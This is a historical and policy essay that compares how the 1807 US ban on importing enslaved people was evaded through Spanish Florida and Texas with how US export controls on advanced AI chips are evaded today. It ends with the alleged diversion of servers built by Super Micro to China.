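# Enforcing the 1807 Slave Import Ban, and What Its Record Predicts About Smuggled AI Chips

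## What the 1807 Act and the AI chip controls forbid

On 2 March 1807 President Thomas Jefferson signed a law that banned importing enslaved people into the United States from 1 January 1808. Slavery stayed lawful in the South, and so did the sale of enslaved people within the country. Planters kept buying, and smugglers brought captives in through Spanish Florida and Texas. American courts convicted few smugglers.

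Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. These processors, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia, train and run large AI models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the restrictions. Chinese companies still want the chips, and some chips reach them through middlemen in third countries.

This likeness raises the question of whether the record of a badly enforced ban from two centuries ago can be used to predict the leakage of controlled chips. Leakage is the quantity of a banned good that crosses the border despite the ban. The comparison covers only enforcement. The first ban concerned human beings, and nothing in chip smuggling is comparable to what traders did to them. The comparison starts with the text of the two sets of rules, because their drafters targeted different people and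 gave officers different powers.

### Why the ban had to wait until 1808

The delay came from Article I, Section 9 of the Constitution, which barred Congress until 1808 from prohibiting the "Migration or Importation" of people whom the existing states chose to admit. Until then Congress could only tax the traffic, at no more than ten dollars a person. According to the Heritage Foundation, Southern delegates to the Constitutional Convention accepted the compromise but had the limit moved from 1800 to 1808.

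States could close their ports to the slave trade, and most did, but South Carolina reopened its ports in December 1803. Customs returns for Charleston show 39,075 captives landed from 1804 through 1807. Keyser (2020), in *The U.S. Slave Trade Acts of 1794 to 1807*, gives about 100,000 for Georgia and South Carolina between 1800 and 1808. That figure covers a wider area and a longer period, but the gap is large enough to suggest that customs officers missed many arrivals even while the trade was legal.

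Before 1808 Congress could still stop Americans from supplying captives to other countries. It first did so in 1794 with *An Act to prohibit the carrying on the slave trade*. Anyone who fitted out a ship in an American port for that trade lost the ship and owed $2,000, and a citizen who carried captives owed $200 for each person. If someone swore to a customs officer that a foreign ship was bound for the slave trade, its owner had to post a bond promising not to take captives for sale abroad within nine months.

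In 1800 the U.S. Congress set penalties for investors in, and crews of, ships that carried enslaved people between foreign countries. An American with a share in such a ship forfeited the share and owed twice its value, plus twice the value of any interest in the captives. Sailors faced a fine of up to $2,000 and up to two years in prison, and commissioned American vessels could seize the ships. A third act, in 1803, added fines for bringing newly imported captives into states that had closed their ports.

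Most of the machinery already existed in December 1806, when Jefferson congratulated Congress on the approach of the date when it could ban slave imports. Congress then passed the ban, to take effect at what the National Constitution Center calls the "first constitutionally-allowable moment".

### Why demand outlasted the ban

Congress banned the import of enslaved people but not the use of their labour. DocsTeach's *Slave Trade Act of 1794*, a teaching page from the US National Archives, notes that the interstate sale of enslaved people remained legal. A planter in Mississippi could openly buy a person from Virginia, and the sale of a smuggled captive might look no different once that captive had been resold a few times.

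Meanwhile, planters had more reason to buy slaves. American cotton output rose from 3,135 bales in 1790 to 177,638 in 1810, 731,452 in 1830 and close to 5 million in 1860, according to Macmillan's *Technology, Cotton, and Slaves*. Output grew partly because slaveholders moved west to plant the 24 million acres taken from the Creek Indians in the Creek War of 1813–1814.

A ban that failed to stop imports could make them more profitable. Josiah Quincy of Massachusetts warned the House during the 1807 debate that a smuggler who escaped the penalty would enjoy "a market enhanced by our ineffectual attempt to prohibit".

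### The 1807 Act, provision by provision

In *An Act to prohibit the importation of Slaves* (1807), the U.S. Congress made it unlawful to bring any "negro, mulatto, or person of colour" into the country from abroad "with intent to hold, sell, or dispose of" that person as a slave. The other nine sections set out penalties and procedures that apply to people ranging from shipbuilders to final buyers.

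| Section | Conduct | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | Building, equipping or sending out a ship for the import trade, or helping to | Loss of the ship; $20,000 for each person involved |
| 4 | Taking captives on board abroad, or carrying them, for sale in the United States | $5,000; loss of the ship and the goods on board |
| 5 | Carrying captives in and selling them | 5 to 10 years in prison and a fine of $1,000 to $10,000 |
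| 6 | Buying or selling a person in the knowledge that he or she arrived illegally | $800 for each captive |
| 7 | Commanding a ship that officers seize under the Act | 2 to 4 years in prison and a fine of up to $10,000; loss of the ship and goods |
| 8 | Carrying enslaved people for sale in a vessel under 40 tons | $800 for each person carried |
| 9 | Sailing along the coast with enslaved people for sale but without sworn papers | Loss of the ship; $1,000 for each person carried |
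| 10 | Landing them without handing over those papers and obtaining a permit | $10,000 |

Section 5 carried the longest prison term but was the hardest to prove, because a prosecutor had to show that the defendant took captives on board meaning to sell them, brought them to an American port and sold them there. Buyers did not risk prison, and they owed the $800 only if they knew that the person had arrived illegally. Congress foresaw smuggling by land, since section 6 expressly covers people from the territory of any neighbouring foreign state, which in 1807 meant the Spanish colonies. The Senate's version of the bill made violations a felony punishable by death, but the House substituted fines and prison. Congress rewrote several of the penalties in 1818 and made slave trading a capital crime in 1820.

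Enforcement relied heavily on private rewards. Half of nearly every fine went to whoever sued for it, a payment known as the informer's share. Naval and customs crews kept half the proceeds of any ship and cargo that a court condemned.

Section 7 gave the President power, "should he deem it expedient", to send armed vessels to cruise wherever he expected violations. Congress did not require patrols or create an office to run enforcement, so the work fell first to the Treasury, whose collectors already watched the ports. Officers could seize a ship of any nation in American waters or hovering off the coast if it carried captives for sale in the United States. On the high seas they could seize only American ships. Congress extended the patrols to the African coast in 1819.

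The coastal rules were meant to stop smugglers from passing off new arrivals as part of the legal domestic trade, in which ships carried enslaved people from Virginia to New Orleans. Sections 8 to 10 banned vessels under 40 tons from carrying enslaved people along the coast, though not on rivers and inland bays. On larger vessels, the captain had to list every enslaved person's name, sex, age and height, together with the owner's name and residence. The captain and owner had to swear that nobody on the list had entered the country since 1 January 1808. A customs officer certified the list, issued a permit and kept a copy, and the officer at the port of arrival checked the captain's copy before anyone went ashore. The 40-ton limit was a compromise between the two houses, and Peter Early of Georgia complained that the law in this form "would not prevent the introduction of a single slave".

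The House argued longest about what should happen to the captives. Section 4 barred the importer, and anyone claiming through him, from holding title to a person brought in illegally. But Congress did not declare that person free, and left the captive "subject to any regulations" that the state legislatures might make for "disposing of" such people. Barnabas Bidwell of Massachusetts had moved a proviso that nobody should be sold as a slave by virtue of the Act. The House split 60 to 60, and the Speaker, Nathaniel Macon of North Carolina, cast the deciding vote against it.

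A naval crew that wanted its half of the proceeds had to keep the captives safe, deliver them to the state's appointee and send the governor a descriptive list. Several states then sold the captives. The Mississippi Territory's act of 1815 ordered a public auction for cash, with half the price going to the informer or the customs collector. North Carolina in 1816 gave the informer a fifth. Georgia in 1817 allowed either a sale or a transfer to the Colonization Society, which shipped people to Africa, if the society paid the costs. These laws turned a seizure into a sale with a clean title, which made it worthwhile for the Bowie brothers to report captives they had smuggled themselves. Courts sometimes undid a sale. In *United States v. Preston* the Supreme Court held that people sold under a Louisiana court's order were free, because a higher court had since reversed the decree behind it.

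### The chip controls, 2022 to 2026

BIS controls exports through licences, each of which permits a particular item to go to a particular buyer. Most goods don't need one, but shipping without a required licence is illegal. The severity of the rule depends on how officials treat applications: a presumption of denial is close to a ban, while case-by-case review leaves room for approval. The requirement also covers resales from one foreign country to another and transfers between companies in the same country. It applies to chips that factories abroad make with American technology, including those the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes for Nvidia.

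To decide which chips need a licence, BIS uses performance thresholds. A threshold is a number that separates controlled chips from uncontrolled ones, whatever their brand. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operand.

Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training AI models in 2023, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800, more than three times the export controls' principal threshold of 4,800.

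The first rule came on 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) describes it as a set of controls on advanced chips, computers that contain them and certain chipmaking equipment. Under it, a chip needed a licence for China only if it passed the processing threshold and exchanged data with other chips above a set speed. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections, and sold them legally in China.

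BIS closed that loophole with new rules on 17 October 2023. It dropped the connection-speed test and added a measure of performance per unit of chip area, to cover small chips that buyers could combine in large numbers. The National Law Review (2023) reported that the chip rule took effect on 16 November 2023 and kept the licence requirement for all of China.

Nvidia again designed a chip to stay under the threshold. The H20 had a TPP of about 2,400, roughly half the threshold, but fast memory and connections. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20, and any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or connection speed, now needed a licence for China. According to Nvidia (2025), the government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and the requirement would last for "the indefinite future". Nellis and Freifeld, in *Nvidia faces $5.5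 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* (2025), reported that the licence requirement also covered AMD's MI308. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before the change, and it wrote off $4.5 billion in stock and purchase commitments, the company reported in May (Nvidia, 2025).

The restriction on H20 sales was imposed for the indefinite future, but by late July, a little over three months later, the administration had signalled that it might allow them again as part of a trade truce with China, according to Fortune (2025). In August it agreed to license the sales in return for 15% of the revenue.

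In December 2025 President Trump went further and approved sales of the H200, which has the H100's processing power and more memory. Its TPP is more than six times the H20's. BIS published the terms on 13 January 2026. Officials review each application case by case, and a seller's shipments of a model to China may not exceed half the volume it ships to American customers. The chips travel from Taiwan to the United States, where an outside laboratory tests them before they go on to China. Routing them through the United States also lets the government collect 25% of the price as an import duty. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, in the same Section 9 that delayed the slave import ban until 1808, and a court may find that the duty is in effect an export tax.

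Nobody in 1808 could apply for a licence to import captives. Chip sellers can apply for export licences, and the rules on which sales are lawful have changed several times in four years, sometimes allowing more sales and sometimes fewer. Counts of smuggled chips from early 2025 and from 2026 therefore measure different things.

All of these rules concerned the physical chip, so a Chinese company could still rent the same processors in a data centre in, say, Malaysia and use them over the internet. BIS had advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity remotely was not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

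The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, in force since 19 November 2026, narrows that opening. Anyone who ships advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that supplies a significant volume of computing to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12,000,000, the computing capacity of about 760 H100 chips, or 760 H100-equivalents (H100e). Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The rule also applies when an operator takes on such customers after the chips have arrived. Officials decide licence applications case by case. Operators that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February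 2027, to obtain a licence. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

The data-centre control, like section 6 of the 1807 Act, depends on knowledge. The modern definition is broader because the export regulations count being aware that something is highly probable as knowing it. BIS also now expects chip sellers and data centres to find out who owns their customers.

The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, the resale or transfer of lawfully sold chips to buyers barred from having them. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing. It rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from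 the last days of the Biden administration that BIS had never enforced.

Some of this may change, as BIS is taking public comments until January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster says some of the agency's statements about the legality of earlier remote-access arrangements are contestable.

The 1807 Act was meant to keep captives out of the United States, while the chip controls are meant to keep goods from reaching another country. Under the 1807 Act, the landing place, the buyer and the plantation were all within reach of American courts. Under the chip controls, American officials have power over the designer and the first sale, but the last buyer is in China, where they cannot seize a chip or question its owner without the Chinese government's consent. In form, the chip rules more closely resemble the acts of 1794 and 1800, with which Congress tried to control Americans' part in the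 slave trade between other countries. How much this difference weakens a forecast based on the 1807 Act depends on where smugglers got around each ban.

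## Smuggling captives through Spanish Florida and Texas

After 1808 most smugglers landed captives in Spanish Florida or Spanish Texas, where American officers had no authority, and then took them over the border instead of sailing into an American port. Customs officials call this transshipment, which means sending goods through a third territory to hide their origin or destination.

Few of these captives came on voyages that Americans organised to Africa. In *The United States and the Transatlantic Slave Trade to the Americas, 1776-1867*, Marques (2013) found only 21 voyages in the Voyages database, the standard record of the transatlantic slave trade, that landed, or set out to land, captives in North America after the ban. Five began in US ports, four of them in 1807, before the ban took effect. American slave traders turned to Cuba, where Spanish law still allowed the trade, and left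 smuggling into the United States mostly to privateers.

A privateer was a privately owned warship commissioned by a government at war to capture the enemy's ships and sell their cargoes. Spain's American colonies were fighting for independence, and their leaders issued commissions to foreigners. *Privateers of the Americas* (Head 2015) describes more than a hundred of these vessels, whose crews lived in the United States and used Baltimore, New Orleans, Galveston and Amelia Island to sell what they captured. By the late 1810s, some of the most valuable Spanish ships at sea were slave ships bound for Cuba. Spain had agreed with Britain in 1817 to end the trade by 1820, and traders were rushing captives to the island before the deadline.

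### From the slave ship to the plantation

A privateer captured a slave ship and brought it to a base just outside the United States. A court set up by the base's commander declared the capture lawful, for a fee. An agent for American planters bought the captives there, took them across the St Marys River into Georgia or the Sabine River into Louisiana, and sold them inland, where buying a slave was legal.

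American officers had little chance to act before the river crossing, because the capture took place at sea under a foreign commission and the first sale was on Spanish soil. Intercepting the captives therefore depended on watching a long, thinly settled border.

Until 1814 the main base had been inside the United States. The brothers Jean and Pierre Laffite ran it from Barataria Bay, in the swamps south of New Orleans, as middlemen between privateers and Louisiana buyers. They sold at least 142 captives between 1809 and 1812, according to Marques, and 415 in a single sale in 1814. American forces raided the bay that September. The Laffites then helped defend New Orleans against the British, and President Madison pardoned them in February 1815, according to the National Park Service's *Jean Lafitte*. The raid showed that the government could close a base on its own territory, and after the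 war the privateers worked from Spanish territory.

### Amelia Island

Amelia Island was the northernmost part of Spanish East Florida, across the St Marys River from Georgia. On 29 June 1817 the Scottish adventurer Gregor MacGregor landed there with armed men from Charleston. The Spanish garrison in the town of Fernandina overestimated his strength and fled, so he took the town without firing a shot, according to the history website We're History. MacGregor proclaimed a "Republic of the Floridas" and set up an admiralty court to rule on captures at sea. Privateers soon arrived with captured ships, and captives were the most valuable cargo.

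MacGregor left within three months. In September the French privateer Louis-Michel Aury moved in from Galveston, raised the Mexican flag and issued even more commissions. Stafford's *Illegal Importations* (1967), a study of enforcement along the Florida coast, reports that Aury sold more than 1,000 Africans in less than two months.

Stafford took that figure from an earlier historian, and it is hard to check. People at the time valued the contraband that Aury's men smuggled at about half a million dollars, most of it captives. Marques calculates that this would equal 1,500 to 2,000 people if all of it had been captives. Ship records show far fewer, as Kelley and Lovejoy (2016), in *The Origins of the African-Born Population of Antebellum Texas*, found only two slave ships in the Voyages database that reached the island in 1817. A total above 1,000 is still plausible because privateers had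 little reason to keep records, but nobody has confirmed it ship by ship.

The Georgia Archives' *Ninety-five African Slaves, Libel for restitution* documents one group's journey along the route. In October 1817 privateers allegedly took 95 Africans from the Portuguese ship *Jesus Nazareno*, which was sailing to Havana. The privateers brought the captives to Amelia Island and sold them to William Bowen, an agent for a Savannah merchant, who took them through Georgia to Creek territory. Stafford writes that other smugglers hid captives in the swamps until they could sell them, and that a chain of trading posts ran from the head of the St Marys River to the upper country. These smuggling gangs, known as "Moccasin Boys", reportedly also captured and sold hundreds of people who had escaped slavery.

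### The Indian agent

Bowen brought his captives to David Mitchell's plantation. Mitchell had resigned as governor of Georgia in 1817 to become the federal government's agent to the Creek Nation, at $2,000 a year. The agency lay on Indian land between the Georgia coast and the new cotton country further west, so smugglers who had crossed Georgia could keep captives there under a federal official's protection. When Major John Loving told Mitchell that he was thinking of buying Africans at Amelia Island, Mitchell replied, according to one witness, that Loving could bring them safely through Indian country to the agency, where Mitchell would protect them.

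The army was already suspicious in January 1818. A Colonel Brearly had ordered a man, whose statement is in the Digital Library of Georgia, to watch the Africans on Mitchell's plantation and to take charge of them if anyone tried to move them to a distant state or territory. The man often saw an Augusta merchant named Gross in close conversation with Mitchell and Bowen. This was probably Jared Groce, whom Kelley and Lovejoy call Mitchell's accomplice. Groce later led more than ninety enslaved people to Texas, some of whom had almost certainly come through Amelia Island.

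Mitchell denied smuggling. He had written to the district attorney, William Davis, about the Africans on 2 January, and in his reply, held in the Newberry Library, Davis referred to them as "detained by you". Mitchell could present himself as an official holding illegally imported people until he got instructions. Attorney General William Wirt, himself a slaveholder, did not believe him, and concluded in a fifty-page report in 1820 that Mitchell had "prostituted his power" to help break the 1807 Act for money. Some of Wirt's evidence was hearsay, but he also had letters and sworn statements that connected Mitchell with groups of as many as 54 and 88 Africans. Buyers at Amelia Island could get what the traders called a prime slave for $250, and others for $175 to $200. President Monroe dismissed Mitchell in 1821, three years after the army had begun watching his plantation.

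### What happened to the captives whom the navy seized

American troops and a naval squadron occupied Amelia Island in December 1817, though Stafford gives November. The government relied on an 1811 resolution that let the President occupy parts of Florida to keep them from passing to another foreign power. Smuggling was one reason for the occupation, but the United States had also wanted Florida for years, and planters feared the communities of escaped slaves there.

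During the occupation, the warship *Saranac* captured three ships carrying 261 captives and sent them to the federal court in Savannah. The U.S. Marshal there refused to take charge of captives because the law provided no money to keep them. The customs collector, Archibald Bulloch, put forty of them to work on his own plantation and wrote to the Treasury Secretary that he had done so out of humanity.

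Two other Savannah men found a way to sell captives through the court. Thomas Charlton, who soon became the city's mayor, and James Bulloch, the court's clerk, offered to look after 102 captives from a ship called the *Tentativa*. They gave the court a $20,000 bond, about $196 a person, which they promised to pay if they did not return the captives. They then auctioned the captives in front of the courthouse. Each winning bidder gave a bond of his own, which was in effect the purchase price, because everyone understood that nobody would return the captives. The captives were initially valued at more than $300 each, so if bidders paid that much, Charlton and Bulloch cleared over $10,000.

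William McIntosh, the customs collector at Darien, Georgia, complained to the Treasury in March 1818 that people the navy had captured were "illegally bartered by hundreds" in Savannah. The state laws described earlier let officials sell captives openly, and private men in Savannah did the same through bonds. Either way, the captives still ended up on plantations, even though the smuggler might lose his ship. Secretary of State John Quincy Adams had the Savannah dealings investigated in 1820, but the district attorney could not get enough evidence against the Bulloch family.

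### What customs officers had to work with

Before the navy acted, enforcement fell to customs officers, whose letters describe how few men and boats they had. In 1820 the collector at Mobile, Alabama, was responsible for the coast and islands from the Chandeleur Islands, off Louisiana, to the Perdido River, the border of Spanish Florida. He had one small boat, four men and an inspector to use against what he called a "confederation of smugglers and pirates."

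In Louisiana an officer learned that two schooners from Galveston had gone up a bayou, sold part of their cargoes and stored the rest. He could not get anyone to help him capture them, but he seized some wine that had come on one of the ships and called on local men to help guard it. Some refused, others deserted while on guard, and the following night the smugglers took the wine back from those who were left, according to his letter, which the U.S. Congress printed in 1820.

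Naval officers made the same complaint about the local people, and because they had warships, they had less reason to make their position sound hopeless than officers who wanted more boats. The commander of the *John Adams* wrote that many people in Georgia were too willing to help the smugglers. The captain of the frigate *Congress* reported much the same of the people along the inlets west of New Orleans.

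The government in Washington knew about the smuggling. The papers John Quincy Adams assembled in late 1817 include three letters from Beverly Chew, the customs collector at New Orleans, dated 1 August, 30 August and 17 October of that year. Chew called the privateers at Galveston a "motly mixture of freebooters and smugglers". The Treasury Secretary sent extracts to the State Department on 21 November, nearly four months after the earliest letter. The navy did not drive the smugglers out of Galveston until 1820.

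### Florida after the United States took it

Spain agreed to cede Florida in the treaty that Adams signed in 1819, and the United States took possession in 1821. In May 1821 Andrew Jackson, the incoming governor, told Adams he had heard of associations that planned to bring Africans into Florida before the change of government. The associations presumably expected that captives already there would enter the American market without crossing another border. Jackson hurried to take possession and asked the navy to watch the coast as far as Tampa Bay.

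The transfer removed the part of the route where American officers could not act. Traders could no longer hold auctions at Fernandina under a foreign flag, and any ship that landed captives in Florida was breaking American law. In 1822 Congress added a fine of $300 for each person brought into the territory from abroad and declared that such people were free. That April the revenue cutter *Alabama* brought two British sloops and an American one into Pensacola from the Florida Keys, with fifteen or twenty Africans on board.

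The smugglers still had a long and nearly empty coast and neighbours who would not inform on them. In June 1826 John Rodman, the collector at St Augustine, heard that the schooner *John Richard* had sailed to Nassau to fetch about a hundred slaves. He expected the crew to land them on the Gulf coast near Tallahassee, and doubted that anyone there would try to stop the landing. The same year a colonel asked for a larger patrol boat after a brig full of Africans anchored for some time in Tampa Bay. He heard about the brig roughly a week after it left, from local Indians whom the smugglers had bribed to keep quiet.

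Some customs collectors also got little help from other federal officials. In 1823 the collector at Pensacola asked the U.S. Attorney, William Steele, to sue a captain from New Orleans under the coastal rules of the 1807 Act. Steele answered that he could not prosecute such offences in the name of the United States. The collector complained that if Steele was right, anyone could break the law with impunity. William Pinkney, the collector at Key West, wrote in 1827 that the two revenue cutters meant to support him were no use at all.

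Rescue by the government did not guarantee captives their freedom. In 1827 the Spanish slave ship *Guerrero*, carrying 561 Africans, ran aground near Key West while fleeing a British cruiser. The crew forced two American salvage vessels to carry about 250 of the Africans to Cuba. An American patrol ship brought 121 to Key West, where the marshal held them. Since 1819 the law had called for the government to send rescued captives to Africa, but the Navy Secretary reported in 1828 that Congress had not provided for their removal and that the marshal had been advised to hire them out. Officials sent 252 people to Africa between 1819 and 1830, according to Stafford, and hundreds more disappeared while working on plantations.

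Even so, Stafford found nothing in Florida in the 1820s on the scale of Aury's reported sales. The loss of Amelia Island as a haven was probably one reason, though other causes also reduced smuggling after 1820. Individual landings continued, but there was no longer an open market next to the border where agents could choose among several shiploads. The United States ended that market by annexing the territory, which is not an option with the countries that chips pass through today.

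### Galveston and the Sabine

The haven on the Gulf coast lasted longer. Aury set up at Galveston, in Spanish Texas, in 1816 under the authority of a member of the rebel Mexican Congress. He commissioned about twenty privateers and held an admiralty court, as he later did at Fernandina. When he left for Florida in 1817, Jean Laffite took over the island. One recollection in the Texas History Trust's *The Papers of Mirabeau Buonaparte Lamar, Volume IV, part 2* describes two of Laffite's captains cruising off Matanzas, Cuba, capturing a vessel with forty captives and some goods, and sending it into Galveston.

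Having learned from the loss of Barataria, the Laffites built barracks for captives on the Texas side of the Sabine River, the border with Louisiana, and made buyers come to them. Privateers delivering lawful goods to New Orleans carried cryptic messages that captives were ready for sale. Buyers paid in Texas and had to get the captives across the border themselves. According to the captain of the *Congress*, ordinary cargo from Galveston went through the New Orleans customs house, while captives and other valuable cargo went in by the inlets.

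The slave import ban had little to do with the end of the trade. Pirates captured an American vessel in Matagorda Bay, and the Spanish minister in Washington complained, according to the local history site TXGenWeb. In 1820 the navy sent the brig *Enterprise* to evict Laffite, and he sailed away.

### How the Bowie brothers bought legal title

James Bowie and his brothers John and Rezin were among Laffite's customers. They reported themselves to customs because the 1807 Act denied them title to the people they bought from him.

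John Bowie described the method in an account printed in *DeBow's Review* in 1852 and transcribed in Bryan and Hanson's *Annotated Bibliography of Primary and Secondary References to the Trans-Atlantic Human Trade* (2023). The Bowie brothers bought forty people from Laffite at a dollar a pound, an average of $140 each. They took them into the United States, handed them to a customs officer and named themselves as the informers. The U.S. marshal auctioned the captives, and the Bowies bought them back and received half the price as the informers' share. The marshal's bill of sale entitled them to sell the forty people anywhere in the country.

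John Bowie did not give the auction or resale prices, so the table uses a hypothetical example in which planters would pay $600 a person. It covers one group of forty captives, first with open bidding at the auction and then with bids of only $200.

| For 40 people | Auction at $600 each | Auction at $200 each |
|---|---|---|
| Paid to Laffite | $5,600 | $5,600 |
| Paid at the auction | $24,000 | $8,000 |
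| Informer's half returned | $12,000 | $4,000 |
| Total cost | $17,600 | $9,600 |
| Resale at $600 each | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| Profit | $6,400 | $14,400 |

The rebate meant that the brothers paid only half of what they bid, so a $600 bid cost them $300. If a planter outbid them at $600, they still made money, because they collected $300 as informers for a person who had cost them $140. As long as the auction price was above $280, they could not lose. They did best when they kept the price down, and the National Park Service says that they threatened rival bidders with violence, though John Bowie did not mention threats.

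He said that the brothers carried on until they had made $65,000 and soon spent it all. That cannot be the profit on the forty people alone, since it would come to $1,625 each. By the figures in the table, making that much would have taken about 400 people, or ten such groups, with open bidding, and about 180 people, or between four and five groups, with bids held down to $200. Either number is possible in the two years or so that the scheme could have run, between Laffite's takeover of Galveston in 1817 and March 1819, when Congress ordered that captives from such seizures be sent to Africa, so the marshal could no longer sell them. But the $65,000 is a family story, which Bowie told from memory more than thirty years later without giving dates or the number of trips.

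Historians also disagree about which law entitled the informer to a share. Marques cites the federal act of 1818, which gave informers half of forfeitures, while the National Park Service cites Louisiana law. Either way, the scheme worked wherever officials auctioned the captives and paid the informer half.

### What Head's count covers

The best count of this traffic comes from the historian David Head, who listed privateers that landed captives in North America or were seized by American officers. He found 30 cases between 1810 and 1820, involving about 4,000 people, with 21 of the cases in the last five years. He estimates that privateers supplied 70 to 75% of all captives landed in North America in that decade.

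Head's list includes only cases that someone recorded at the time, often an officer or a court, so his figure of 4,000 omits landings that nobody reported. It also omits captives brought in by smugglers who were not privateers, such as merchants who bought people in Cuba and carried them across in small vessels. The list stops at 1820, before the Cuban trade to Texas began. On the other hand, the figure includes people whom officers intercepted, though many of them ended up in slavery anyway.

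### Texas under Mexico and the Republic

Before 1820 Texas had almost no plantations, and most captives who landed there were taken on to Louisiana. Cotton planting made Texas a destination in the 1820s. By then it was part of Mexico, which had become independent of Spain in 1821 and also banned the import of Africans. The African slave trade was illegal in Texas under every government (Robbins 1972, *The origins and development of the African slave trade into Texas, 1816-1860*).

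Smugglers brought captives to Texas from Cuba because they cost less there than in New Orleans. Kelley and Lovejoy explain that slaves were expensive in New Orleans during the cotton boom of the 1830s, and that many planters had come to Texas to escape their debts. Some planters, such as the McNeel brothers, went to Cuba to buy captives for their own land, while speculators such as Monroe Edwards bought them to resell. Kelley and Lovejoy estimate the total for the decade at about 1,000 people. On one voyage from Cuba, more than thirty of sixty Africans died of cholera.

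Ojo, a sixteen-year-old boy from the collapsing Oyo Empire in West Africa, was one of those who survived the passage. In 1834 or 1835 he came ashore on the San Bernard River, at a camp belonging to the slave trader James Fannin. Ten years later he was still enslaved, and was married with five children. He disappears from the records after 1862.

The war of independence from Mexico weakened enforcement further. On 28 February 1836 the schooner *Shenandoah* sailed past the port of Velasco without reporting. *The African Slave Trade in Texas* (Barker, 1902) quotes the report of the collector, William Fisher, who chased the ship upriver and found 171 captives whom the crew had already landed. He returned them to their owner, Monroe Edwards, in exchange for a bond for their value, and asked his government for instructions. The committee that considered his letter declined to recommend anything,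 because the "private rights of several of our valued and respected citizens" were involved. The navy had also caught smugglers with captives off Amelia Island, and there too a bond left the captives in the hands of slaveholders.

The new Republic of Texas allowed slaves to enter only from the United States, so smugglers reversed the old route. They landed Africans on the American bank of the Sabine and ferried them across to Texas as though they had come from Louisiana. A New York newspaper described the practice in December 1836, and the British consul in New Orleans reported it the following May. The land around the river mouth was empty and full of inlets, and officers from either country had to stop at the river. The Texan government intended to ask Washington for a naval vessel off its coast and a force at the river mouth. By 1839 the American collector at the Sabine reportedly had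 a strong force.

Some captives may still have gone the other way. In 1855 a Galveston newspaper claimed that a ship had landed 200 Africans at the Sabine in 1836 and that smugglers had taken them into Louisiana. But British officials reporting on what seems to be the same voyage could not find out whether anyone had landed, and had heard a story that the owner was murdered and the captain sailed off with everyone on board. Much of the evidence for Texas is similarly uncertain. In *The Illegal Slave Trade in Texas, 1808-1865*, Hammack discusses a 1902 letter from an eighty-year-old veteran who remembered giving a fish to captives at Velasco in 1837, and asks how reliable such a memory is.

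In July 1843 a Houston newspaper denied that smuggling through the Sabine continued. Its editor had an interest in defending Texas, but he also argued that money was so scarce that a captive would not fetch $100 in cash, too little to cover the smugglers' risks. According to SlaveVoyages' *Texas Bound* (2023), the lawful coastal trade was bringing several times as many enslaved people to Texas from other American ports as arrived directly from Africa and the Caribbean. The United States annexed Texas in 1845, making the Sabine a boundary between two states and bringing anyone who landed captives on the Texan coast under American law.

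## Moving controlled AI chips through third countries

Smugglers in Florida and Texas kept captives away from American officers until the last border. People who divert AI chips to China mostly send them through customs, with papers naming a buyer in a country the seller can supply without a licence. The chips travel by ordinary freight, usually inside data-centre servers, and someone along the route sends them on to China.

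Most details about these routes come from prosecutors in the United States and Taiwan. A few defendants have pleaded guilty, but courts have not tested most of the other allegations.

### Finding a buyer who looks genuine

A smuggler first needs a buyer whom the seller will accept. In a case in Tampa, Florida, prosecutors allege that a company called Janford Realtor acted as the buyer of chips bound for China. The company had never completed a property deal, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

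Buying the chips inside the United States can be legal. Jack Burnham, an analyst at the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, explains in CyberScoop's *We’re only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* (2026) that export laws aim to stop components from leaving the country and do not block Chinese firms from buying them inside it. As a result, prosecutors often charge smugglers only with evading customs.

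Smugglers then choose a destination that raises no questions. In a Los Angeles case, the shipments were labelled for Malaysia or Singapore, and prosecutors said that exports to those countries did not need a licence at the time. A customs officer reading the export papers would have found nothing wrong. The lie was about what would happen after the chips arrived, and officers could discover it only by following them. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes three people who allegedly tried to get millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian hardware company and ship them to China through Thailand.

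### Super Micro's pass-through customer

The largest case involves Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder who sat on the board and ran business development; Ruei-Tsang Chang, who managed the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* calls Sun a "fixer".

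According to the indictment, Liaw and Chang told executives of a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The defendants, Company-1's executives and brokers with Chinese customers allegedly used encrypted messaging apps to agree on quantities, delivery addresses in China and ways to keep Super Micro's staff from noticing.

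The servers held Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a reading of the indictment. Exporting any of the three to China required a licence, and nobody involved had one.

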